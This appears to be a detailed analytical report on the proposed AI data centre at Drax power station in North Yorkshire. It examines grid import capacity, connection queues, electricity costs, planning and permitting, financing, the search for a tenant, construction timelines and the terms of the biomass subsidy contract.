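Science Works's finding on tenants is more direct evidence of weak demand than its finding on construction, but it is not conclusive. Companies such as Google and Amazon build data centres for their own use and don't need tenants, and other customers often ask developers to keep deals confidential. Some operators also start building before they have found tenants.

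A late connection can also leave a site without a tenant, because few customers will sign for computing capacity without knowing when it will have power. Loughton had a tenant until October 2026. A count at the end of that month could have listed it as a site without one, which would look like weak demand even though its trouble began with the grid.

Rental figures from Savills suggest that demand has been fairly strong, at least around London. The share of UK data centre space that is empty fell from 27 per cent in 2016 to 8 per cent at the start of 2026, according to Compare the Cloud's *UK Data Centre Vacancy Hits 8%* (2026), and customers took a record 217 MW in 2025. Alexander argues that much of today's capacity is unused, which fits the low electricity consumption. Demand can be strong even if much of the capacity is unused, because a customer may rent space long before filling it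 with machines, and operators keep some equipment in reserve.

Then in the first quarter of 2026 customers took only 19 MW. Compare the Cloud attributes this to a shortage of supply, which is not fully convincing, because developers completed 48 MW that quarter, more than twice what customers took, and 8 per cent of the country's 1,803 MW would be over 140 MW of empty space. Large AI customers may still have found no single site with enough space. The low figure may also mean little, since a single contract can change a quarter's total and customers had taken 96 MW in the previous quarter.

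London has 91 per cent of the capacity that Savills counts, and Savills considers the cloud computing market outside the city fairly shallow. This matters for North Yorkshire, although AI models, unlike many business services, can be trained far from their users.

Even strong demand for data centres would not use all the capacity in the queue. Ofgem describes many developers pursuing relatively few customers. Some hold several sites as insurance against delays and need to sell only one or two to make a good return. If five developers each contract for 200 MW hoping to attract the same cloud company, the queue contains 1,000 MW for 200 MW of real demand. Four of the five projects will fail for lack of a customer, however quickly the network companies can connect them.

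### The price of electricity

Anthony at GridteamAI thinks the cost of electricity is the best single explanation for why developers have built so little of the queue. In the second half of 2025, very large business users in the UK paid 21.76p per kilowatt-hour including taxes. This was the highest of the 14 countries in the government's comparison and more than twice the median of 10.47p. French users paid 6.23p. Clark and colleagues cite the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, which found that powering a data centre costs four times as much in the UK as in the United States.

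Electricity for a 100 MW data centre running at full power all year would cost about £190 million at the British price and about £92 million at the median price. The chips cost more than the difference of nearly £100 million a year. If the initial £2.5 billion for Drax's first phase had to be recovered over five years, that would be £500 million a year before any electricity. Leaving the equipment idle for a year while waiting for power could therefore cost more than several years of high electricity prices.

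High electricity prices probably do send some projects abroad, especially those that could run anywhere. They explain the length of the queue less well, since they should discourage people from joining it. They also don't explain Loughton, because British electricity was already expensive when Microsoft agreed to the project in 2025, and it was the connection date that changed in the following year.

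A late connection is therefore likely to do more damage than the price of power to a developer with a committed customer. An earlier connection date is not enough for a developer with no customer, and the partners at Drax are in that position until an anchor tenant signs.

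## How a connection built to export power could supply a data centre

The partners at Drax hope an early electricity supply will attract a tenant. The lines and substation beside the power station could physically carry 100 MW to a data centre, since they once carried nearly 40 times as much away from the site. But Drax has not said whether it has enough import capacity to supply one. Using the existing equipment could save years of construction, though NESO still has to agree to the new use.

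### The equipment already at Drax

Each generator at the station produces electricity at a little over 20,000 volts. A transformer raises this to 400,000 volts, and a short link carries the power to National Grid Electricity Transmission's substation next door. There, metal conductors called busbars connect the station's links to the lines to the rest of the country.

All of this equipment can carry power in either direction. Engineers sometimes send grid power backwards through a generator's transformer while the generator is off. Power stations also have smaller transformers that bring in electricity for pumps, fans and fuel conveyors when nothing on the site is generating. So Drax must already draw some power from the grid.

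A transformer from one of the closed coal units could carry more than six times a 100 MW load. But the voltage on its lower side suits a generator, so a data centre would need further transformers to reduce it. If the coal units' transformers are original, they are about 40 years old. Drax has not said whether they still work or whether the data centre would use them.

The data centre's operator would also want at least two independent supplies, because even an established connection can fail for a long time. At Cruachan, a hydroelectric station that Drax owns in Scotland, two generating units lost their grid connection in December 2025 because of a problem with the local network company's equipment. Drax's *Half year results for the six months ended 30 June 2026* (2026) gives 2027 as the date for the repair. Cruachan's other units can keep earning money in the meantime, but a data centre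 that lost its only supply would have to shut down or run on backup generators for a year.

A smaller, 132,000-volt substation stands next to the 400,000-volt one. National Grid recently had to upgrade it for developer TagEnergy's 100 MW battery, according to Solar Power Portal's *National Grid substation upgrade enables 100MW BESS to connect to transmission network*. National Grid's contractor extended the busbars, upgraded the protection and control systems, and installed a tripping scheme, which can disconnect the battery automatically if a fault would otherwise overload the network.

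The battery is a good comparison because charging it at full power draws as much electricity as the data centre's first phase would. Its connection needed new equipment even at this well-equipped site, but TagEnergy's chief executive said in The Engineer's *UK’s largest grid-connected battery plugs in at Drax substation* that the project had connected "without significant delays".

However, a data centre is harder to supply than a battery because it runs day and night. TagEnergy's 200 MWh battery fills in about two hours, and its owner can charge it when the network has room. If a tripping scheme cut off a data centre, its operator would need enough backup power on site to keep the computers running.

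### What the 4 GW of grid access covers

In its results for the first half of 2025, Drax included 1.3 GW of "current non-biomass capacity" in its 4 GW total, according to DirectorsTalk's *Drax Group delivers stable H1 results and higher dividend*. That matches the output of the two closed coal units, so the 4 GW is almost certainly export capacity.

Drax does not say which of two measures its 4 GW figure refers to. National Grid's *Connections process FAQs* distinguish a generator's connection entry capacity, the most its equipment could send into the network, from its transmission entry capacity, the contracted amount. The first is often higher, to leave room for changes in output without new infrastructure. If Drax gave up some of its transmission entry capacity after closing the coal units, its present right to export would be less than 4 GW.

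NESO publishes these rights in its *TEC Register*, which it updates twice a week. The register lists each generation project's connected export capacity, any increase or reduction still to come, and the date of the change. The Drax site's import capacity is not public. The register has no column for it, and Drax does not give the figure in its November announcement, on its project page or in its 2026 half-year results.

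Drax is likely to have a right to import some power from the grid to run its pumps and conveyors, but that right is probably in the tens of megawatts and may not cover a data centre that another company operates. Drax would therefore need either a much larger import right than a power station normally has or a new one.

The 2026 half-year results list the data centre as one way to use the 4 GW, alongside more generation and services that help keep the grid stable. Of these, only new generation would need the spare export capacity, so Drax could in principle import 100 MW for the data centre and still build new generators to replace the coal units.

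### Why a right to export does not cover imports

When engineers study a new power station, they check that the network can carry its output away. For a data centre, they check that enough power can reach the site even when the local generators are off. A network that can carry a power station's output may not be able to do this. If a fault cuts off a power station, NESO can call on others, but a data centre that loses its connection has only its own backup.

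AI computing adds a further problem because its demand can change very quickly. When a company trains a large model, tens of thousands of chips may pause or restart almost at once. In a trade press article, Drax cites research suggesting that these swings range from tens to hundreds of megawatts at the largest sites. A 100 MW data centre is at the lower end of that range, and a 400,000-volt substation can absorb large swings. The power station's spinning generators also help to steady the voltage nearby, so engineers would need to check that it stays within limits when no generator is running.

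They would also have to review the protection, the devices that detect a fault and open a circuit breaker to isolate it. A data centre feeds far less current into a nearby fault than a generator does, so settings chosen for the power station may not suit it. The data centre's own protection can also affect the grid. In July 2024 a line fault in northern Virginia led data centres drawing about 1,500 MW to switch to their backup supplies almost at once, which left the grid with a sudden surplus of power.

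Separate meters for the power station and the data centre are useful partly because of Drax's subsidy. From April 2027 Drax will have a Contract for Difference (CfD), which tops up its income to an agreed price for each unit of biomass power and requires it to pay back any excess. If a single meter measured only the net flow from the site, 100 MW of the station's output would go unrecorded whenever the station and the data centre ran together. Separate meters avoid this and also let the data centre buy its power from the public grid during the first phase, even when most of it physically comes from the generators next door.

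Generators and consumers also pay different charges. A generator's yearly network charge depends largely on its export capacity, even if it doesn't use all of that capacity. Consumers pay under other tariffs, and they also contribute to the cost of balancing the system and subsidising renewable power. A power station doesn't pay several of these charges on the electricity it uses to generate power. The data centre would normally have to pay them, even if its power came through the station's old transformers.

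### Changing the contract

Drax could ask NESO to amend the power station's existing agreement to include 100 MW of import for the data centre. Alternatively, the partners could set up a separate company and apply to NESO for a new demand connection at the same substation.

The November announcement fits an amendment slightly better than a separate contract, because Drax is to manage the imports. With an amendment, Drax would probably hold the import right and send the power to the data centre over its own cables. A separate contract might suit lenders better, since the data centre could keep its supply if the power station closed or was sold.

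An amendment probably would not let Drax avoid the queue. Under the reformed connection rules, a significant change to a contract has to go through the same windows and gates as a new project. An extra 100 MW of import would very likely count as significant, because it could overload the network just as a new data centre of the same size could.

The target date suggests that Drax has either applied for a contract already or expects a faster route than the ordinary one. Getting a contract can take about 17 months, so if Drax applied only when it announced the partnership in November 2026, it might not have one until April 2028. That is after the data centre is supposed to open, and it leaves no time for construction.

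Drax could plausibly have applied earlier. NESO accepted new demand projects until the end of June 2025, and Drax told investors about a possible data centre of more than 1 GW in its results for the first half of that year. But the company has not said that it applied, and its conditions for the first phase still include approval from the system operator.

Stan reports that Drax is working with the grid operator to repurpose capacity, but Drax has not explained what that involves. It cannot simply exchange 100 MW of export capacity for 100 MW of import, because the network's spare capacity in one direction is a poor guide to its spare capacity in the other. Physical equipment is easier to reuse. Each closed coal unit had its own place at the substation, with a circuit breaker and a link to the busbars. If National Grid Electricity Transmission could assign one or two of these places to the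 data centre, it might avoid another substation extension like the one it built for the battery.

NESO could also offer the 100 MW with conditions. The law firm CMS mentions ramped and non-firm connections among the flexible arrangements under discussion in early 2026. A ramped connection increases the import capacity in steps, which suits a data centre that takes a year or more to fill with chips. If the connection is non-firm, the network operator may cut the supply when the grid is under strain. The data centre could probably open sooner on such terms, but Radiant would have to find a tenant willing to accept them.

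The existing site should save the most time in construction, because the new cables could run mostly across the company's own land. Richard Gwilliam, who is responsible for the power station's future, emphasises this advantage in Drax's *The UK needs to think differently about its electrical infrastructure*, writing that reusing the site would meet demand without "waiting a decade for network reinforcement".

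Whether the data centre can connect sooner depends on where the network needs reinforcing. The site's existing equipment can remove the need for a new transformer or cable at Drax, but it cannot relieve an overloaded line 50 miles away. If the connection study finds such a line, the data centre may have to wait for the same works as other projects in the area, as the Loughton project apparently has to. Drax has a better chance of avoiding this because the network around it once had to handle the output of six large units. But neither Drax nor NESO has published a study showing whether the project can bypass the queue.

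### When the power station is idle

The flow through the substation would depend on how many of the station's four biomass units were running. Ignoring the small amount of power that the station itself uses, the figures are:

| Power station | Data centre | Net flow at the site |
|---|---|---|
| All four units, 2,600 MW | 100 MW | 2,500 MW out |
| One unit, 650 MW | 100 MW | 550 MW out |
| No units, 0 MW | 100 MW | 100 MW in |

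When even one unit runs at full power, the site still exports power overall, and the data centre reduces the flow on the lines. The network has to supply power only when the station is idle or nearly idle. The connection still needs enough import capacity for those periods, because the data centre cannot stop every time the generators do.

The station will be idle much more often once the CfD starts. The contract covers about 6 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, which the four units could produce in about 2,300 hours, or 96 days, at full power. That is about 26 per cent of what the station could produce in a year at full power. In the first six months of 2026 it generated 7.0 TWh, about 62 per cent of its maximum for that period. Drax puts the contracted amount at roughly 30 per cent of baseload output, probably after allowing for maintenance.

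How often the site imports power depends on how Drax spreads its 6 TWh of generation over the year. If it ran all four units at full power, it would generate the total in 96 days and the site would import for the other 269. A constant 100 MW load uses 0.88 TWh a year, and the site would import about 0.65 TWh of that while the station was off. If Drax instead ran one unit continuously, it would generate 5.7 TWh and the site would almost never import.

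The power station's actual running pattern will probably be closer to the first. Drax told investors in July 2026 that from April 2027 it would run up to 2.6 GW in line with the system's needs and take advantage of volatile prices. That means generating at high output when power is scarce and expensive, and stopping when wind and solar power are plentiful.

The station's likely running pattern should help the engineers a little. It will probably be running on cold, still winter evenings, when national demand peaks and local networks are under the most strain. It will probably be off on mild, windy days and for much of the summer, when demand is lower. But network companies also take circuits out of service for maintenance in summer. In their study, the engineers have to show that the remaining lines could supply the data centre if another failed, with no help from the power station.

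On a cold, still evening when NESO needs all 2,600 MW from Drax, the data centre would use 100 MW, leaving the rest of the country with about 4 per cent less from the site. Another power station would have to make up the difference. The same would be true of a new 100 MW load anywhere in Britain, because a good grid connection does not add to the total supply.

### Congestion between north and south

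Much of Britain's wind power comes from Scotland and the North Sea, while most electricity is used further south. On windy days the power lines between them can reach capacity. NESO then pays wind farms north of the full lines to switch off and pays other power stations, usually gas-fired, to generate more to the south. This cost £1.7 billion in 2024/25, 64 per cent more than the year before, according to NESO data that Drax cites.

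Whether a data centre in Yorkshire eases grid congestion depends on which lines are full. If the lines from Yorkshire to the Midlands can carry 10,000 MW and generators north of them have 10,500 MW to send, NESO has to switch off 500 MW of generation. A data centre at Drax could use 100 MW of that power before the power reached the full lines, so NESO would need to switch off only 400 MW.

Now suppose the lines between Scotland and England are full instead, and NESO has switched off 500 MW of Scottish wind. The data centre at Drax is on the English side, so none of that wind power can reach it. A power station in England has to produce the extra 100 MW, and the Scottish wind farms stay off. The data centre neither worsens nor relieves the congestion. A data centre near Edinburgh or Aberdeen would have used some of the wasted power.

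A site in London would not help in either case, so Yorkshire is a better place than the south-east for a large new load, and Scotland is often better still. On calm days power may flow north, and a load in Yorkshire would add to that flow, but the lines usually have more room then.

Yorkshire's advantage should grow after 2029, when the undersea cable Eastern Green Link 2 is due to start bringing Scottish wind power to the 400,000-volt substation at Drax, as The Engineer reports. The cable will carry up to 2 GW and bypass the congested lines at the border. A data centre at Drax could then use Scottish wind power that could not otherwise reach England, although its first phase would take only a twentieth of the cable's capacity.

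The cable will also increase the load on the lines leading away from Drax. With the cable and all four biomass units at full power, the substation would receive 4.6 GW, compared with the nearly 4 GW that the old station could send out. This should not happen often, since Drax plans to run mainly when wind power is scarce. When it does, consuming 100 MW at the site would slightly reduce the load on the lines.

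These are general effects, and neither Drax nor NESO appears to have published a study of how the data centre would change power flows in Yorkshire. Drax's *Low emission energy reshapes Britain's grid* summarises an analysis that favours building data centres near strong grid connections and plentiful low-carbon generation. Drax stands to gain from that conclusion, but the example above supports it. According to the same analysis, data centres can relieve the grid by using power when the network has spare capacity and cutting back when it does not. A data centre that draws a steady 100 MW would cut back only if its contract or electricity price gave it a reason to.

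### Whether it is fair to reuse the connection

Developers starting on undeveloped land may see the Drax plan as queue-jumping. A state-owned board built the power station, and electricity customers paid for the lines that serve it. Drax now owns the site and hopes to have a data centre running there in early 2028, while some developers elsewhere have been offered connections for 2037 or later. In an industry survey cited by Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, 48 per cent of developers named access to power as the biggest constraint on their schedule. An early connection could therefore be worth a great deal to Drax, which would have gained it largely because it owns the site.

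Gwilliam argues that existing infrastructure is one of the country's most under-used assets, and that reusing it is the fastest way to supply large new loads. On this view, leaving the old equipment idle would not give anyone else an earlier connection, and would mean either one fewer data centre or a later one that needed more new equipment.

Gwilliam is right about the equipment that only Drax can use. A developer in London would gain nothing if a transformer on a private estate near Selby were left idle. The argument is weaker for the substation and the lines beyond it, which other customers share. If the network around Drax has room for another 300 MW of demand and nobody else wants it, a 100 MW data centre would not delay anyone. If the network has room for only 100 MW and a nearby factory has already applied for it, giving that capacity to Drax would delay the factory. In that case,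 the order in which the two applied should matter more than who owns the older connection.

A separate complaint is that Drax may have kept all 1.3 GW of export capacity from its closed coal units, unused since 2023, while wind farms and batteries waited for theirs. If so, Drax would have been paying network charges for it, and British rules have generally let connected generators keep capacity they do not use. But those charges were for a right to export, so they give Drax no claim to import power ahead of other consumers, and the data centre would not use the unused export capacity.

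The first phase is only 0.13 per cent of the data centre capacity waiting in December 2026, too small to make much difference to the queue. It matters more as a precedent. Britain closed its last coal power station in 2024, and several of the old sites still have large substations beside them. If their owners could all add data centres ahead of existing applicants, a developer's place in the queue would depend partly on who had bought a power station. Such cases would be easier to judge if NESO published import capacities and application dates, as it does for exports, because rival developers could then see whether Drax had waited its turn.

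## What must happen before the first phase can start in 2028

Besides the right to import 100 MW, Drax says the first phase needs planning permission, other regulatory approvals, an acceptable tenant, commercial agreements and a final investment decision by each partner. Drax had announced none of these by early December 2026, though it hopes to open the first phase in the first quarter of 2028.

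| Condition | Who decides | Usual time | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning permission | North Yorkshire Council, or a government minister | 13 weeks or more at a council, about 16 months nationally | Application in preparation |
| Import contract | NESO, after a study by National Grid Electricity Transmission | Up to about 17 months | None announced |
| Permit for backup generators | Environment Agency | Several months, sometimes a year | None announced |
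| Tenant | The customer and the partners | No standard time | None announced |
| Commercial agreements | The partners | Several months | Only an agreement to develop a partnership |
| Final investment decision | Each partner separately | Weeks, once the other conditions are met | None |

### Planning permission

Most data centre developers apply to the local council for planning permission, which for Drax is North Yorkshire Council. Councils in England have 13 weeks to decide on a major application, but often agree a longer period with the developer.

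According to Willis, in *Plans to build data centre at Drax power station*, Drax has already sent the council an outline of two proposed three-storey buildings, totalling about 4,960 square metres, on storage land north of the power station. That could be enough space for 100 MW because AI chips are very densely packed. About 800 racks would hold that much computing capacity, and they might take up 2,500 square metres, including aisles. Cooling and electrical equipment would need much of the rest.

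The earlier documents, which Willis calls a planning application, were probably a screening request, because in November 2026 Drax was still aiming to begin the planning process "in the coming months", according to the newsletter article *Brookfield plans £20bn AI data centre at Drax power station* (Sean, 2026). A screening request asks a council whether a project needs an environmental impact assessment, a detailed study of the project's likely effects on things like wildlife, air quality and the climate. The assessment can take most of a year.

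The council decided that the data centre did not need an environmental impact assessment. On its campaign page *North Yorkshire Council*, Foxglove objects that the council accepted Drax's own description of the effects as "of local significance only", even though the site is already the country's largest source of carbon emissions. Foxglove also points out that Drax may later power the data centre from its biomass generators.

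Whether the objection succeeds may depend on how closely the first phase is tied to the others. English courts do not let developers avoid an assessment by splitting one project into smaller ones. Drax can argue that the first phase would run on grid power and could operate even if the partners built nothing else. Opponents can answer that Drax now presents the first phase as the start of a £20 billion development. A minister can overrule the council's screening decision, and a court can cancel a planning permission that was based on a faulty one. Either would probably prevent the first phase from opening in early 2028.

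The alternative is the national route, which England uses for projects such as power stations and motorways. A data centre developer can ask a minister to treat its project as nationally significant. The Planning Inspectorate, a government agency, then examines the application, and the minister decides. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026) would guide these decisions. The department published the draft on 28 October and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

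A parliamentary committee is also examining the draft. It called for evidence on 4 December and planned its first hearing for 7 December, with witnesses from National Grid, NESO and Ofgem, according to Business Quarter's *Data centre growth tests electricity infrastructure* (2026). The committee is accepting written evidence until 21 December, so ministers are unlikely to adopt a final version before 2027.

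The national route is too slow for the first phase. Examination and decision take about 16 months, so even an application submitted in December 2026 would not be decided until about April 2028. The draft policy is also aimed at data centres above 100 MW, and the first phase may be slightly smaller. The national route would suit the later phases better, because they are much larger and have no fixed opening date.

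Drax's best chance of meeting its target is therefore a quick decision by the council. National planning policy now favours data centres, and the council has supported one at Drax before. The council was a partner in a bid to make the area an AI Growth Zone, according to the York and North Yorkshire Combined Authority's *York and North Yorkshire stands ready to deliver pioneering AI Growth Zone*. That support doesn't guarantee permission, since councillors have to judge the application on planning grounds.

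The government rejected the growth zone bid, Harrison-Broninski reported on 7 October in *UK government rejects bid for biomass-powered AI growth zone* (2026). The reasons reportedly included a lack of convincing plans for the power supply, environmental concerns and unclear benefits for local people (ServerNews, *Великобритания отклонило заявку на создание 1,2-ГВт «углеродно-отрицательного» ИИ ЦОД*, 2026). The decision does not stop Drax from seeking planning permission. But Clark and colleagues note that data centres in growth zones get faster grid connections and lower energy bills, and Drax's first phase will have to do without both.

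### Public consultation and opposition

Drax said in November that it would soon begin consulting local people. Drax and Brookfield also expect to set up a voluntary community fund, separate from any payments the council requires for planning permission.

Permanent jobs may be a weaker selling point. Clark and colleagues cite a £10 billion campus at Blyth in Northumberland that should create 400 full-time jobs on site. At the same ratio of jobs to investment, the first phase at Drax would create about 100. Drax's stronger argument is that the whole development could keep the power station open and preserve the existing jobs there.

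The most visible opposition so far comes from national campaigns. Action Network's *Stop Drax's Dirty Data Centre* hosts a letter from the Stop Burning Trees Coalition asking Brookfield, Radiant and Qai to abandon the partnership. The letter cites an estimate by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that the project would burn 4.9 million tonnes of wood a year and release 8.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Those figures are about right for 1,000 MW of biomass power running all year, but they don't apply to the first phase, which would use a tenth as much electricity and buy it from the grid.

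The campaign could still affect the first phase, because it is aimed at the investors. A technology company with climate targets might also hesitate to become the main customer at a site best known for burning wood.

### Network and environmental approvals

NESO's decision on the import contract could come at about the same time as the council's. If Drax applied before the queue closed in June 2025, it should have an offer by the end of January 2027, when the last offers for existing projects are due. It would then have 90 days to sign, so it could have a contract by the start of May. A later application would make the 2028 target very hard to meet.

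The data centre will also need an environmental permit if it relies on diesel generators for backup. The Environment Agency requires one when a site's generators can burn fuel at a combined rate of 50 MW or more. Diesel generators turn roughly 40 per cent of the energy in their fuel into electricity, so backing up a 100 MW load means burning fuel at about 250 MW. The agency can assess the permit application at the same time as the council considers the planning application, so this need not lengthen the schedule.

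### The missing tenant and the £2.5 billion

The first phase would cost £25 million per megawatt, more than twice Ofgem's average construction cost of £9.5 million, mainly because its cost includes the chips. If construction at Drax matches the average, about £1.55 billion of the £2.5 billion would be left for chips and the equipment around them.

That may not be enough to fill the site. A 100 MW data centre could hold about 58,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, which leaves £27,000 for each. Analysts estimate that a 72-chip Blackwell rack costs around $3 million, or about £31,000 per chip. Brookfield calls the £2.5 billion an "initial" investment, so the partners may intend to add more chips later, or expect a tenant to bring some of its own.

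The partners need a tenant because the rent has to pay for all this. If lenders provided 70 per cent of the £2.5 billion at 7 per cent, the interest would be more than £120 million a year, and an empty data centre would have no income to pay it. Lenders therefore usually want a long lease with a financially strong customer before they commit. Without one, they would have to rely on selling a specialised building and chips that lose value quickly.

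Brookfield and Qai could in principle pay for the first phase without borrowing, but they would then carry the risk of an empty building. Radiant's plan to find anchor customers before construction starts suggests that they do not want to. Drax cannot take that risk alone. Its market value was close to £3 billion after the announcement, according to Sean, and the first phase would cost more than four-fifths of that.

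A tenant also affects the design. A company training large AI models may want the newest chips, with liquid cooling and little backup power, while a bank would care more about reliability. If the partners finish the design before they have a tenant, they may have to change it and go back to the council for approval.

Drax cannot promise customers a date for the power until it has an import contract, and Microsoft's experience at Loughton will have made them more careful. Radiant can start negotiations now, but a tenant will probably insist on a right to leave if the power is late.

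### Agreements between the partners

The November agreement leaves the partners to settle a lease for the land, terms for importing power through Drax's connection, and contracts for construction and chips. They also have to decide who pays if the connection is late. If Drax is responsible for the electricity and Radiant for the tenant, Radiant could lose the tenant because of a delay to the power, so it will want compensation or the right to withdraw.

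Lawyers can draft most of these contracts while the council and NESO are deciding. The final investment decisions have to come last, because a board that commits £2.5 billion before it has planning permission or a tenant could lose a lot of money. Any partner can still stop the project at that point.

### Working back from March 2028

If Drax applies for planning permission at the end of January 2027 and the council decides within 13 weeks, it could have permission at the start of May. If the import contract, the tenant and the investment decisions are also in place by then, the partners would have 11 months to build the data centre before the first quarter of 2028 ends.

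Very few companies have built a large data centre that fast. In Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe began work in June 2024 on two buildings with a combined capacity of about 200 MW and had them in service by September 2025. The industry regarded 15 months as exceptionally quick. Elon Musk's xAI took only 122 days to install its first 100,000 chips in Memphis, but it used an existing factory building and temporary gas turbines. Eighteen months to two years is more usual for a new building of this size.

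| Construction time | Latest start for an opening by the end of March 2028 | Opening date if work starts in early May 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 months | Early May 2027 | End of March 2028 |
| 15 months, as at Abilene | End of December 2026 | August 2028 |
| 18 months | End of September 2026 | November 2028 |
| 24 months | End of March 2026 | May 2029 |

Even at Crusoe's pace, and even if the partners meet every other condition by May 2027, the data centre would open about four months late. A slower planning decision or tenant search would delay it further.

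The partners could save some time by ordering transformers and cooling equipment before they have permission, although they might lose their deposits if the project failed. They could also use factory-made modules, which crews can assemble on site faster than they can construct a conventional building.

The first phase could open with only part of its capacity. Drax's target is "up to 100MW, operational from Q1 2028", and a first hall of 10 or 20 MW would arguably meet it. A hall of that size could plausibly open in March 2028 if the approvals go well, but the full 100 MW is more likely in late 2028 or 2029.

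### Why the date has moved from 2027

In December 2025 Drax expected the same 100 MW to be running by 2027. domain-b's *Drax Targets Data Centre Launch at Former Coal Site by 2027* argued at the time that reusing an old power station site would be much faster than building from scratch. If "by 2027" meant the end of that year, the new target is about three months later.

Drax has given no public reason for the change. Data Centre Review noted in December 2025 that the timetable would depend on the planning route, the technical design and the economics. A year later Drax had not applied for planning permission. It spent part of that time supporting the growth zone bid, but told reporters it had never relied on that bid alone. Finding investors may have taken longer than Drax expected.

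Drax moved its target back by three months, but it had much less time left to do the same work. In December 2025, it had about two years to get permission and build the data centre before the end of 2027. In December 2026, it had less than 16 months until the new target, the end of March 2028. In October, two weeks before Drax announced that target, ServerNews reported that the first phase might open before the end of the decade, which is a much easier date to meet.

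## Supplying the later phases directly from the power station

The first phase would run on grid power, but Drax hopes to supply the second from its own generators, sending up to 500 MW straight to the data centre over private cables. The two sides would sign a long-term power purchase agreement, which sets a price, or a formula for one, for years ahead. Direct supply should save the data centre some charges, but it would still need the grid as a backup. Drax would need the government's consent to divert the power while its subsidy contract runs.

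### Charges and the price of biomass power

Electricity suppliers collect most of the cost of government policies, such as subsidies for wind farms, through charges on each unit they sell. British rules let some generators sell power to a customer on the same site without a supply licence, and most of these charges don't apply to that power. Drax has not said whether it would use such an exemption.

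The potential saving is large. Very large business users paid about £218 per MWh in the second half of 2025, including taxes. Drax's September *Trading Update* (2026) gives an average price of about £85 per MWh for most of the power it has sold in advance for 2026 to 2028. Network charges, policy costs and taxes account for much of the difference.

Drax could not supply biomass power at £85 per MWh for long without a subsidy. Its new CfD guarantees about £160 per MWh in today's money, a price the government set to allow the company a limited profit. If the data centre paid that much, it would still save £58 per MWh against the grid price, or about £250 million a year on a constant 500 MW. The saving would probably be smaller, because large sites pay part of the transmission network's cost as a fixed annual charge, however little power they import.

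Other customers might have to pay slightly more to make up some of the difference, because policy costs such as wind farm subsidies do not fall when one data centre stops contributing. If the data centre would otherwise have gone abroad, those customers would be no worse off.

### When the generators stop

Each of the four biomass units can produce 645 MW, so one could supply all of phase 2 with 145 MW to spare. Drax has to shut down each unit for maintenance from time to time, and it planned a major outage on one of them for the summer of 2026. With four units it can stagger this work so that at least one is always available.

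A sudden breakdown is harder to cover. A large steam unit that has cooled down takes hours to start, while computers need a new supply within a fraction of a second. Drax could run two units at 250 MW each, so that if one failed, the other could take over the full load. Batteries would supply the shortfall for the minutes the remaining unit needed to increase its output. But steam units are less efficient at low output, and Drax would have to keep a second one running even when the grid didn't need its power.

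The grid could fill the gap immediately if the data centre had the right to import 500 MW, five times as much as in the first phase. Even if it used that right for only a few days a year, the connection study would have to cover the full 500 MW, so phase 2 would go through much the same process as a data centre with no generators. A non-firm connection would be easier to get, but the site would then need enough batteries and diesel generators to cope when both the unit and the grid were unavailable.

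### The subsidy contract

The CfD runs from 1 April 2027 to 31 March 2031. Drax signed it in November 2025 with the Low Carbon Contracts Company, the government-owned company that manages these contracts. Drax's *Low-carbon dispatchable CfD contract agreement* (2025) gives the guaranteed price, or strike price, as £109.90 per MWh in 2012 money. The government had first agreed £113, but changes in exchange rates then made imported pellets cheaper.

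Drax receives a top-up equal to the difference between the strike price and a reference price, which comes from the market for power sold a season ahead. If the strike price is £160 per MWh and the reference price is £85, the top-up is £75. The top-up stays the same whatever price Drax actually sells at, so Drax earns £195 per MWh if it sells for £120 on a windless evening, but only £115 if it sells for £40 on a breezy afternoon. This gives Drax an incentive to run when electricity is scarce.

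The 6 TWh a year that the contract covers is about 26 per cent of the 22.8 TWh the station could produce. The preliminary terms set the limit at 27 per cent and also set minimum output, with higher limits in winter. Pocklington (2025), then the energy department's most senior civil servant, summarised these terms for Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. The terawatt-hour figures below are calculated from those percentages and the station's 2,580 MW of contracted capacity.

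| | Winter | Summer | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum output | 33%, or 3.7 TWh | 11%, or 1.2 TWh | 22%, or 5.0 TWh |
| Most that can earn subsidy | 38%, or 4.3 TWh | 16%, or 1.8 TWh | 27%, or 6.1 TWh |
| A constant 500 MW load | 2.2 TWh | 2.2 TWh | 4.4 TWh |

In summer the data centre alone would use more than the station's subsidised output. Most of its electricity would therefore have to come from extra, unsubsidised generation, which the contract allows.

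Each unit also has a winter minimum of 22 per cent. If the data centre's share didn't count towards this, a unit that ran at full power all winter and gave 500 MW to the data centre would only just pass, with 145 MW, or 22.5 per cent, left for the grid. Drax has to pay for any shortfall. The Low Carbon Contracts Company can end the contract over serious breaches of the generating or sustainability requirements, according to *Drax Power*, a written answer from the energy minister (Shanks, 2026).

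### Who decides on the 500 MW

The signed agreement includes a clause that lets Drax ask for 500 MW, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Drax Turns a 4 GW Grid Connection Into a £20 Billion AI* (2026), though the clause was not in the government's summary of the preliminary terms. Both the government and the Low Carbon Contracts Company would have to agree to the request, after weighing value for money for consumers, energy security and sustainability. Neither Nexithon Technologies nor Stan gives a deadline for the decision or a threshold for any of these criteria.

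The 500 MW may not be enough. If that figure covers only the servers, a 20 per cent overhead would raise the load to 600 MW, and the data centre would have to import the other 100 MW.

Value for money depends largely on who pays the station's fixed costs, such as staff and maintenance. The subsidy is meant to cover these costs on only 6 TWh of output a year. If the data centre paid little more than the cost of the extra pellets, electricity customers would in effect be paying to keep the station open for it. Under the preliminary terms, Drax would also return 30 per cent of its annual profits between £160 million and £210 million, and 60 per cent of any above that. If the data centre raised Drax's annual profits from £160 million to £260 million, for example, consumers would get back £45 million, provided that the profit-sharing rule covered data centre sales.

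The government's case for the contract rests on security of supply. Shanks (2025) told Parliament that replacing Drax with new gas-fired stations by 2027 would carry significant risks. He also estimated that the contract would save consumers £170 million a year in subsidy compared with paying for gas-fired capacity. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, he explained that the government can buy 2.2 GW less backup capacity in its annual auctions because Drax will be available. If 500 MW went to a data centre at times of greatest need, the government would have to replace most of it.

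Replacing the 500 MW might not cost much. Drax's trading updates give a price of £27 per kilowatt for a year of guaranteed capacity from October 2029, or less than £14 million a year for 500 MW. Capacity bought at short notice could cost more. Ministers could also ask the data centre to switch to its own backup power on the few evenings a year when electricity supply is tightest.

### What would be left for the grid

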